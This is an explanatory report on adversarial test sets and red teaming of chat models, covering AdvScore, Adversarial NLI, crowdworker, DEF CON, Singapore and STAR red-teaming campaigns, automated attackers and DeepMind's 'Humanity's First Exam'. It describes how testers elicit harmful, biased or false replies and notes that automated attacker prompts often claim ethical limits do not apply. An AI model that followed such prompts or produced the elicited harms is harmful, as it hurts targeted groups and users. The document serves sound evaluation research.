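Items that the linguist marked as resting on a debatable claim about the world, often an opinion, were about three times as common in round 3 as in round 1. The new sources may again be responsible, because news, fiction and speeches contain more opinions than the opening lines of a Wikipedia article.

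More careful checking cannot settle some disagreements. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some officials have ruled that a burrito is a sandwich. On items like this, a model can learn from the training data which answer most people give, while each human test-taker answers for themselves. The model may then score higher than people without understanding anything better.

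A team can discard such items, as Nangia and colleagues did when they compared models only on unanimous questions. It can also collect many labels for each item and ask the model to predict how people's answers divide. This costs more but keeps the ambiguous language in the test. For multiple-choice questions, Bowman and Dahl also describe pairing one debatable answer with others that are plainly wrong.

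Ambiguity can also cause problems in training. The best-paper talk at the same workshop, by Margaret Li and Julian Michael, was about models that become overconfident on ambiguous cases after training on adversarial data. This could happen if writers look for disagreement with a model and the team keeps only the majority label, because debatable cases then appear in the training data as if they had one certain answer.

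### Measuring models against people

The studies by Phang and colleagues and Vania and colleagues estimated difficulty from models' answers. An adversarial item should also be easier for people than for models, so Sung and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to the answers of both. Their measure, AdvScore, combines three quantities:

AdvScore = margin × (1 + κ) ÷ (1 + δ)

The margin is the estimated chance that skilled people answer correctly minus the chance that skilled models do, where "skilled" means above average for the group. κ (kappa) is higher for items that better separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Sung and colleagues define it through an integral that simplifies to κ = 1 − e^(−α), so it depends only on the item's discrimination, α. δ (delta), a discount for ambiguity, measures how much the estimated chances of success vary among the most skilled people.

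The item from the start of this section has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1.5. If the skilled people have an ability of 2 and the skilled models an ability of 0, the margin is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 and κ is 0.78. If δ is 0.1, the AdvScore is 0.64 × 1.78 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.0. The highest possible score is 2, and a negative score means models did better than people.

Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets, using ten models released between 2020 and 2024:

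| Set | Who wrote it | Margin | κ | δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia writers, with models' answers on screen | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| *Trick Me If You Can* | Quizbowl enthusiasts, with a computer's guesses on screen | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| *Fool Me Twice* | Google employees, against human opponents | −0.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | Researchers, by combining two simple facts | −0.12 | 0.93 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

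The Quizbowl questions had the highest score when the comparison included only the 2020 model, but lost much of their lead as newer models were added. *Fool Me Twice* and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. AdvQA, which Sung and colleagues collected themselves, declined least, but even its margin was only 17 points, and much stronger models have appeared since.

The ranking of the four sets is less certain than it looks in the table, because different groups of people answered them. Eight teams of trivia experts and 165 crowdworkers answered the AdvQA questions, while only crowdworkers answered Bamboogle. One Bamboogle question asks who directed the highest-grossing film, and the human answer printed in the paper is "No idea". A team of trivia experts would presumably have known. Bamboogle's negative margin may therefore reflect who answered as much as the quality of its questions.

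The discount for ambiguity is also weak. δ cannot exceed 0.5, so even maximum disagreement lowers a score by only a third, while perfect discrimination doubles it. In these four sets, the discount was never more than about 10%.

A deeper limitation is that AdvScore places people and models on a single scale of ability. As long as an item's discrimination is positive, the formula always gives the abler test-taker a better chance of answering correctly. Every such item therefore gets a positive margin if skilled people are abler on average than skilled models, and a negative one if they are less able. AdvScore can therefore show whether people beat models on a set as a whole, but it is much less informative about which questions are responsible. A single scale also cannot represent what happened in Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa was better than BERT on one kind of item and worse on another.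 Vania and colleagues suggest using several abilities instead of one, which could represent such cases but would need more data.

Sung and colleagues turned to trivia writers because crowdworkers in their preliminary trials had often written ambiguous or badly formed questions, such as "Who led the final siege of Constantinople?" The answer depends on which siege counts as the final one. The trivia writers' questions still needed checking. Of the 399 they submitted, 182 were left after an editor and the expert players had objected to the unclear or unnatural ones.

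## Red teaming: lay people and specialists testing chat models for harm

An editor can usually fix an unclear trivia question so that it has one right answer, but often can't do this with a request to a chat model for advice, a story or an opinion. Many replies would be acceptable, and people disagree about which ones would do harm. Researchers usually look for harmful replies by red teaming, which means trying to make a system behave harmfully or wrongly so that its developers can record the fault and fix it.

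The lack of an answer key also changes who counts as an expert. A remark about an ethnic group may sound harmless to outsiders but demeaning to members of the group, who have heard it used against them. Their experience is then a form of expertise, like that of the anti-hate organisation staff whose interviews shaped HateCheck. Judging technical hazards takes specialist training instead. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous only if they would work, which is a matter of fact that few people are able to judge.

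### Crowdworkers who judged their own attacks

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 US crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's chat models. The workers chose their own topics and tried to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which the instructions did not define further. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4, much as workers in Dinan and colleagues' dialogue-safety campaign had judged their own messages.

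The campaign produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Each size came in four versions:

- a plain model that had seen one example of a conversation
- a model that had seen 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a model with a filter, which generated 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model that Anthropic had trained to produce replies with good scores

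Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. The version with the filter was the hardest to defeat, though it often avoided harm by giving evasive replies. The 14 examples made no noticeable difference, even though they had reduced offensive replies in an earlier test with fixed prompts. People may have been a harder test because they could adapt to the model's replies.

The trained version became harder to attack as it got larger when measured by the scoring model, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend. Anthropic had trained this version to get good scores from the same kind of model, so those scores are weak evidence that it had become safer.

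About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, counting both successful and failed ones. A statistical analysis showed that some workers were much better than others at producing harmful replies. Most were paid per set of five conversations, and some saved time by repeating one request with a few words changed. Paying the workers cost at least $60,000 in total, or about $1.50 per attack and $4.40 per attack that the worker who made it considered a success.

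Other people often disagreed with those ratings. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, and Fleiss' kappa across the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the scale to success or failure, still below the figure of about 0.7 for the labels in Adversarial NLI. If each person counts about 35% of attacks as successes, a kappa of 0.49 means that a second person would reject roughly a third of the attacks the first person counted as successes.

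Some workers asked the models for instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug, and Ganguli and colleagues were also unsure whether these workers had the expertise to judge the answers. A worker without it might count convincing nonsense as a successful attack. The team suggested bringing in specialist organisations and letting workers flag attacks that an expert should judge.

Specialists might also have thought of other attacks. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write computer code, although the training data included some code. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the crowdworkers' almost 39,000 attempts. The comparison isn't fair, because the staff knew the models well and may have spent any amount of time testing them.

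### Public contests

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight chat models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. According to the organisers' Business Wire statement, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 220 of them were community college students, so the event mixed lay people with professionals. Participants had 50 minutes to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. The three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

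Each challenge had its own definition of failure. Participants might have to make a model get a calculation wrong, describe an invented place as real or, according to the slides in *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, claim to be a licensed therapist. Independent judges reviewed the submissions and awarded points. ITPro Today gives some success rates from the organisers' later report:

| What the model had to do | Submissions judged successful |
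|---|---|
| Get mathematics wrong | 76% |
| Give false information about geography | 61% |
| Give false information about the law | 45% |
| Overcorrect for bias, for example by praising only minority groups | 40% |
| Say that a group of people is less valuable than others | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

These percentages do not measure how often people made the models fail, because participants held 17,469 conversations but made only 2,702 submissions, or about one for every 6.5. The order of the rows is also hard to interpret, because the models' developers had probably worked harder to prevent the failures at the bottom, but those failures are also harder to prove. Judges can easily confirm a wrong sum but may disagree about whether a reply excuses forced labour.

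The results cannot be used to rank the models either. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the report's summary, explains that the data do not identify which company's model produced each reply. Some companies provided research models with little safety training, and others provided systems with extra layers of protection. The summary does not compare hackers with students.

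At DEF CON 2024, the organisers tried a different standard, defining a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes a shift from one-off prompts towards more realistic evaluation. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 in bounties. The standard avoids some arguments about what is harmful, because judges can compare a reply with what the developer promised. In this case, however, the documentation was deliberately written to describe more than any model could achieve.

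A public contest can also identify skilled testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, open to any adult living in the US. The 457 people who enrolled tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organisers then recruited a team for a second event from the 30 highest scorers, who had a wide range of backgrounds. Kennedy and colleagues argue that public testers bring a variety of experience that developers' own teams lack. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that helped run these contests. The paper does not compare the public's results with those of a professional team.

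### Local knowledge in Singapore

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence organised an exercise on stereotypes in Asian languages and cultures. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 specialists from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, tested four models over half a day. Most were not AI experts. They wrote as ordinary users would, in English and in a language of their region. When a reply seemed biased, they flagged it and explained why, and an annotator decided whether to accept the flag.

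The specialists' knowledge first affected what they looked for. The organisers started from a benchmark of social bias designed for the US, which does not cover caste, but the Indian group made caste a priority. Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country tends to favour older people.

Local knowledge also helped people recognise a failure. One model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners in which the gambler had a Chinese name, the drunkard an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. A reader who doesn't know the names or the local stereotypes would see nothing wrong with it.

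Annotators accepted a larger share of flags in the regional languages than in English:

| Type of bias | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Region or nationality | 48.9% | 64.8% |
| Gender | 47.2% | 69.6% |
| Wealth and social class | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Specific to one country | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All flags | 49.2% of 829 | 67.2% of 1,380 |

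IMDA cautiously takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards were weaker outside English. But staff connected with IMDA judged the English replies, while an annotator from each country judged the replies in that country's language. The local annotators may have noticed more or been less strict. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that weaknesses were again worse in regional languages in the 2026 challenge. That makes a real language gap more plausible, although IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) had switched from stereotypes to data leaks.

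The 2024 report's claim that bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use is less well supported. The percentages are shares of the replies participants chose to flag, not of all replies. Unlike ordinary users, participants also earned points for finding bias. About 86% of the accepted failures took only one prompt, but participants earned three points for a failure after one prompt and only one point for a failure after three.

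In a second stage, 308 people from seven countries took part online over 12 days. Annotators accepted 60.8% of the online participants' flags, almost the same as the specialists' 60.4%. The specialists averaged about 25 accepted failures each in half a day, compared with about six for each online participant. IMDA does not say how much expertise the online participants had, and they could spend as little time as they liked, so these figures are only weak evidence that specialists are faster but no more accurate.

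Annotation was the hardest part of the project. In one disputed case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as a lack of regional inclusivity, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. Other prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and the model may just have picked the group mentioned first. IMDA suggests checking for this by reversing the order, which is the same idea as an invariance test in CheckList.

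### Matching people to the groups affected

Singapore's specialists both provoked the replies and decided which ones to flag, so their results do not show which job needed local knowledge more. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) separated the two jobs. Its 225 attackers, all living in the US, held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. A program gave each attacker instructions, including which safety rule to make the model break and how hard to push. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a target group by race, gender or both.

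Members of the target group carried out half of these attacks, and other people the rest. Two raters then judged each conversation and explained their decisions. If they disagreed strongly, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. For hate speech and stereotypes, the team normally chose raters from the target group, but it also sent some conversations to outsiders for comparison. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their own fields.

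Belonging to the target group did not make people better attackers. Members got the model to break the intended rule in 26% of conversations and other people in 29%, a difference that could be due to chance. But membership did affect how people judged hate speech. Raters from the group found a violation in 50% of those conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, which could again be chance. The paper gives the outsiders' combined figure as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, but both are lower than the 41% for each category, so the correct figure is uncertain.

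The members differed from outsiders in what they objected to, not just in how strict they were. They more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. There is no answer key for deciding which group was right. Weidinger and colleagues therefore rely partly on an argument about legitimacy, that the people a remark targets should have more say in whether it is offensive. That is a reasonable basis for choosing judges, but it does not settle disagreements within a group.

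Krippendorff's alpha across all policy areas was only 0.50. Many disagreements were about the rules. For example, raters disagreed on whether a story that contains a stereotype "promotes" it. Clearer rules might resolve some of these cases without changing the raters.

Careful rating took the project 1,622 hours, about as long as the 1,614 hours spent attacking. Each took nearly 12 minutes per conversation. Anthropic had avoided most of the rating time by letting attackers rate their own attacks, but then could not know how many of their successes other people would accept.

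The random instructions made it possible to compare target groups fairly, because letting attackers choose their own targets could have skewed the results. Neither race nor gender alone made a significant difference to the model's failures, but the model produced stereotypes about women of colour more readily than about white men.

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those from Anthropic's campaign, DEF CON and real users who had flagged a bad reply. Two topics, advice and a mixture of software and image analysis, made up 44% of the users' conversations but only about 1% of each campaign's. Users may have flagged many of these replies as useless rather than harmful. Even so, testers rarely reached the situations where users most often ran into trouble, whether they chose freely what to try or followed detailed instructions.

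### Professionals and automated testers

Professional teams have practical experience that the public lacks, but they seldom publish results that allow a comparison. In *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel et al. (2024) conclude from the experience of Microsoft's team that automation helps to cover more risks, that people remain crucial, and that social harms are common but hard to measure. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) also describes manual testing as critical for finding new kinds of weakness, although programs increasingly write the attacks and judge the replies. Both papers base these views on informed opinion rather than a controlled test.

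Automation does not remove the need for specialist judges. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a program that can attack a model in pursuit of goals the program was not trained on. Other software judged whether the attacks had worked. According to the paper, human judges would have been better, but some replies would have needed specialists to decide whether they were harmful. Ganguli and colleagues had the same problem with their crowdworkers.

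No published study seems to have compared lay people, professionals and programs attacking the same model under the same conditions. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts, but on security challenges. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) explains why even comparing people with programs is difficult. Human participants range from experts to beginners, so their average is a poor measure of what a skilled person can do. A program can also make far more attempts, which may give it a low success rate even if it finds more failures in less time.

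Human testers and automated methods often receive different instructions, which can also distort comparisons between them. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people usually start with the objective and often list what is off limits, while those for programs usually assign a role and often include a statement that ethical limits do not apply.

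To measure the effect, the team took instructions from five real exercises with human testers, including Anthropic's. It adapted each set to three kinds of harm, described at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and the team tried every attack on five other models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. A single model judged the results.

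Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they were moderately specific. They also succeeded more often with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with more successes, and those that explicitly defined harm with fewer. The team found the same patterns when one of the most capable models available served as both attacker and target.

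The result for level of detail is the most convincing, because the team varied it deliberately within each set of instructions. Length, examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so their effects are hard to separate from the texts' other differences. The attackers were programs, and people may respond differently. But success varied even though the attacker's skill was the same throughout. If a professional team with its own instructions finds more failures than a group of lay people, the difference may be due to its instructions rather than its expertise.

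The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that who the testers are and what instructions they receive can strongly affect what a red team finds. It also says that a team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low, especially when the team had little access or time.

The choice of judge can matter just as much. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harm to identical replies from two models. The success rates changed with the method, and in one comparison, changing the method also changed which model looked safer. The test covered only English prompts from a single collection, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. Because of this effect, success rates from Anthropic's crowdworkers, the DEF CON judges and an automated system cannot show which testers were best, even if all the testers had attacked the same model.

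## Frontier models: whether lay-level questions still defeat them

In 2019, crowdworkers needed roughly ten minutes of work to find a confirmed error in one of the best language models at the time. No team seems to have repeated this on a large scale against a current frontier model, one of the most capable general models available. The closest evidence comes from newer models' scores on the old test items and from a set of everyday questions that Google DeepMind published in November 2026.

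### Newer models on Adversarial NLI

Recent studies mostly use the third round, the hardest of the three:

| Year | Model | Preparation | Score on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | RoBERTa | Trained on all three rounds and other sets | 44.4% |
| 2024 | Six models from Meta and Mistral, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B | Up to a few dozen solved examples in the prompt | None above 70% |
| 2026 | Gemma 3 27B | 24 solved examples | 66.8 |
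| 2026 | Qwen 3 30B | Solved examples | 64.1 |
| 2026 | Phi-4 | 6 solved examples | 63.9 |
| 2026 | Three smaller models of the same families | 1 to 55 solved examples | 50.4 to 53.2 |

The first row comes from Nie and colleagues, the second from *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), and the rest from *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026). The 2026 scores are macro-F1 rather than accuracy, and each is the best of several prompt designs, so they slightly overstate the models' performance. Even so, the better models score about 20 points higher than a RoBERTa model trained on the workers' own items, though they were shown at most a few dozen of those items.

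The newest study tested Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4, which are small open models from 2024 and 2025. There seems to be no published score for the leading models of late 2026. Two years earlier, Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major large language model released with a score on an inference benchmark, and that score was low.

The scores also depend on more than reading ability. Perez and colleagues found that solved examples raised their models' best scores by 2.35 to 6.84 points. A handful of examples can teach a model little English, but it can show where the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" falls in the set. Differences in how models draw such lines may also help explain why, in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, scored almost 14 points below the much older GPT-4o (57.7% and 71.4%).

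### How much headroom disputed labels leave

A perfect reader would not score 100% on Adversarial NLI. The linguist who worked with Williams and colleagues rejected 2.2% of the labels in round 3, and about 3% of items across the rounds were ambiguous. If a perfect reader agreed with the official label on half of the rejected and ambiguous items, the highest possible score would be about 97%, roughly 26 points above GPT-4o's.

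The true ceiling may be lower, because a crowd of readers turns up disagreements that one expert misses. ChaosNLI has labels from 100 people for each of its items, which were taken from older benchmarks and had divided the first labellers. Madaan and colleagues used these labels to examine 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. On one item, 31 of the 100 people had chosen the same label as the model.

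A more recent model shows the same pattern. In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol matched the most common label on 71.3% of the MultiNLI items in ChaosNLI at the lowest level of agreement tested. On the items with the strongest agreement, it matched 98.3%, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched all of them. Both models answered without extended reasoning. There is almost no room left for improvement on ordinary inference items with a clear answer.

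ChaosNLI doesn't include Adversarial NLI, so we can only guess how many of Adversarial NLI's items have disputed labels. If 20% did and a perfect reader lost half of them, the ceiling would be 90%, still 19 points above GPT-4o's score. For disputed labels to explain all of GPT-4o's errors, 57% of the items would have to be disputed, which is hard to believe because the set's checkers agreed about as often as SNLI's. So the workers in 2019 found real weaknesses that GPT-4o still had. A frontier model would probably do much better, since GPT-5.6 does well on clear MultiNLI items, but those items weren't written to fool a model.

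If such a score does appear, researchers will need to check it for memorisation, since the items and their answers have been public for years. Madaan and colleagues looked for inflated scores in two models they had trained themselves and found no convincing sign of any. This offers little reassurance about Adversarial NLI, because nearly every item shared at least one run of eight tokens (words or parts of words) with the training data, leaving hardly any items without overlap for comparison. The overlap is probably due to the passages coming from public sources.

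### How DeepMind chose its easy questions

Results on old questions can't show whether people could write new ones that models would fail. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to collect questions that are easy for most people but that leading models still sometimes get wrong. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark of specialist questions. One task is to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

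The team began with widely shared posts on X and Reddit in which people showed off elementary mistakes by newly released models. It added items from public lists of failures and from elementary-level reasoning exams, which gave a pilot set of 500 prompts. By sorting these, the researchers arrived at 23 separate skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule or doing simple sums. They then wrote new seed prompts for each skill, and a seed had to meet three conditions:

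- It tested only one skill, so that a wrong answer would point to a particular weakness.
- At least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got it wrong at least once in four tries.
- It was simple to explain, relatable enough that anyone could solve it with common sense or by looking, and surprising when a model failed.

The second condition was much easier to meet than the rule in Adversarial NLI's loop, because one wrong answer out of 20 was enough. If every model had a 95% chance of answering a seed correctly each time, the seed would still pass about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95^20). The filter therefore let in many questions that models fail only occasionally, as well as ones they reliably get wrong. The models on the panel, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were also older than the best ones in the final results.

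In all, 321 seeds met the conditions. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, which cover 20 of the 23 skills. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), each family consists of a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. At least three of four human raters had answered each seed correctly.

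### One right answer or sixteen

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and scored them in two main ways. Pass@1 is the share of single answers that are right. Family pass^4 is the share of four-prompt families in which the model gets every prompt right on all four tries, or 16 right answers out of 16.

Suppose a small exam has ten families, and a model answers each of the 40 prompts four times. It gives 160 answers, of which four are wrong, so its single-try score is 97.5%. Its family score depends on where the errors fall:

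| The four wrong answers fall in... | Single-try score | Family score |
|---|---|---|
| One family | 97.5% | 90% |
| Two families | 97.5% | 80% |
| Four families | 97.5% | 60% |

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the family measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal lists GPT-6.2 Astra first on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on the family measure, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

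The top models' errors must be concentrated in a small number of families. If a model with a 97% single-try score made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families (0.97^16), and the top models did far better than that. For Astra, 7.6% of families is about ten. If nearly all of its wrong answers fell in those ten, it got roughly three in ten answers there wrong. A developer could examine those ten families for common features, which would be much harder if the errors were scattered across the exam.

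Even on the difficult families, the top five models all scored 100% on a looser measure that gives credit for success within four tries. Kelly and colleagues therefore describe the problem as one of reliability, in which models have a skill but don't always use it. This matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised, since a long task gives it many chances to make a mistake.

A frontier model can answer the same question differently each time, which also affects how a team should run an adversarial campaign. In the older campaigns, a worker won as soon as the model gave one wrong answer. Under that rule, a worker who keeps resubmitting one draft to a frontier model will eventually win. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one wrong answer. A team would need to test each winning draft several times before paying for it, and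 report how often the model failed.

### People on the same questions

Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the top five models' scores. The human–model gap for Astra is therefore about −7 points. People scored lower even though the selection favoured them, since most of the raters had to be able to answer each seed.

This weakens the claim that easy questions still defeat the best models. People could still be ahead on the family measure, since some of the raters' mistakes were presumably careless, and a person who has worked out how to count the mugs in one picture will probably get the next three right too. But a single-try score can't establish this. A fair comparison would have the same people answer whole families several times.

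Most of the failures were also of a kind that earlier crowdworkers had no opportunity to find, since 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that these errors included misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). More time to reason helped the models much less with these tasks than with text.

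Text-only prompts make up 228 of the 544 prompts (42%) but account for at most about 27% of the wrong answers. The workers who wrote Adversarial NLI and the questions in *Beat the AI* worked only with text. A team that repeated those campaigns today with short written passages would be asking its workers to look for failures where frontier models are strongest.

### Who wrote the exam, and who might write the next one

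Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds themselves. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, so they would usually be classed as experts, though their questions require no special knowledge. Their expertise lay in knowing where to look and being able to try each idea on five models. The exam is good evidence that lay-level questions can still defeat frontier models, but it isn't evidence that a crowdworker could find such questions at a reasonable cost. Nor can an error rate be calculated from the 321 successful seeds without knowing how many ideas failed.

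Ordinary users did contribute the first clues, through the posts that the team collected. Unlike paid crowdworkers, these users work with the models for their own purposes, in huge numbers, and a few of them post a mistake because it is funny. Researchers pay nothing for this search, but it favours mistakes that make a good screenshot. The team kept that bias in the exam by requiring "shock value", so the share of each kind of error is weak evidence of which errors users meet most often.

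Along with the exam, Google launched a public contest on Kaggle, its website for data science competitions. Entrants have three weeks, until 15 December 2026, to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong, and winning entries may help shape later versions of the exam. The prizes are worth $50,000, though Rojas reports that they are Kaggle merchandise, not cash. The contest had no results as of early December.

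The contest may give the first large sample of questions that the public wrote to defeat models this strong. Comparing it with the older campaigns would require the organisers to publish all the attempts, including the failures, and to say how many of the claimed errors other people confirmed. The entrants would still not be typical crowdworkers, because many Kaggle users work with data or are learning to, and people who enter for merchandise and recognition probably enjoy this kind of puzzle.

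Google has kept 432 of the exam's prompts private and published the other 112. This should protect the exam from memorisation for longer than Adversarial NLI, whose items anyone can download. But outsiders can't check the answers to most of the prompts, and experience with other benchmarks suggests that some will be wrong or debatable. The best model fails about ten families, so two or three faulty ones would noticeably change its score.

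### Whether crowdworkers still write their own text

Workers in a new paid campaign could ask a chatbot to do the writing, a problem that hardly existed in 2019. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed text that they believed a language model had written.

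The 44% is a share of researchers, not of workers or answers, so a researcher who caught one worker counts the same as one who caught hundreds. Researchers who had met the problem may also have been more willing to fill in a survey about it. But many cases must go unnoticed. Among researchers with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had seen model-written text, which may mean that newer researchers miss it. Nine respondents admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

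Velutharambath and colleagues cite two estimates of the share of crowdworkers who use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues put it at 30% to 40% for text production in 2023. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular for academic studies, said they used language models for open-ended questions. The second figure could well be too low, because it relies on people admitting to something they may not be supposed to do. Neither study was about writing questions to defeat a model, and workers paid for each win may behave differently from workers paid to fill in a text box.

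Researchers have few dependable ways to catch workers using language models. Of the 44 who had noticed it, 28 cited a style that seemed machine-like and 28 cited answers that arrived too quickly. Nine had heard it from the workers themselves, and only five had used detection software. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, such as warnings, attention checks or blocking copy and paste. According to the research they cite, such measures reduce the use of models but don't end it.

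Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet reliably tell human text in such studies from text written with a model's help. The title of *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) suggests a more optimistic view of the newest models' abilities. But even a good detector has little to work with in a test item, which is often a single sentence, half of which a worker may have changed.

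### What a chatbot does to an adversarial item

In an opinion survey, a chatbot's answer is not the person's opinion. Using a chatbot to write a test meant to defeat models causes other problems. The most obvious is that a chatbot tends to propose familiar types of questions that it can answer itself, and a similar target model will usually answer them correctly too. The loop rejects these drafts, so they waste the worker's time but do not harm the test.

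The drafts that get through are a bigger concern. If a chatbot supplies both the question and the official answer, and the target model gives a different answer, the chatbot may be wrong. A worker who didn't write the question would find it hard to notice the error. Studies cited by Velutharambath and colleagues have found that model-written text is more uniform than human-written text, so a test set with many chatbot-written questions is likely to cover fewer kinds of failure.

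Checkers can also use chatbots, which could do more harm than anything the writers do. Suppose the target model gets a valid item wrong, an honest checker confirms such an item 95% of the time, and the item is kept if at least two of three checkers confirm it. If all the checkers are honest, more than 99% of these items are kept. If a third of the checkers instead ask a chatbot that makes the same mistake as the target, each checker's chance of confirming the item falls to 63%, and only about 70% are kept. The items lost this way are those that both the chatbot and the target get wrong, which a test of frontier models most needs to keep. These numbers are invented, but a team with a limited budget should probably supervise its checkers more closely than its writers.

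### Giving writers a model on purpose

Help from a model can be useful. The best version of the question-suggesting program in *Models in the Loop* made crowdworkers about five times as successful against ELECTRA. The program generated many questions for each passage and showed the worker a selection. Bartolo and colleagues tested several ways of choosing which questions to show, including those the generator rated most probable, those a question-answering model answered least accurately, and those on which that model had the lowest confidence.

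A chatbot that a worker uses secretly hasn't been trained on successful attacks, as this program was, and has no access to a target model's answers to guide the selection, so a worker who pastes in a passage gets whatever question the chatbot generates. The researchers also knew which workers had the program's help, so they could measure its effect and compare the resulting questions with those that people wrote alone.

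Having workers choose and repair suggested questions could work well for testing frontier models, since people may find it easier to recognize a simple, fair question about a picture than to guess which simple question a model will get wrong.

The gain might not be as large today, for two reasons. A program that generates questions in bulk could find the weak spots of a small model like ELECTRA, but may not find those of a frontier model. Training a similar program would also require many everyday questions that frontier models get wrong. Humanity's First Exam has made only 112 prompts public, and the best models already answer many of them correctly every time.
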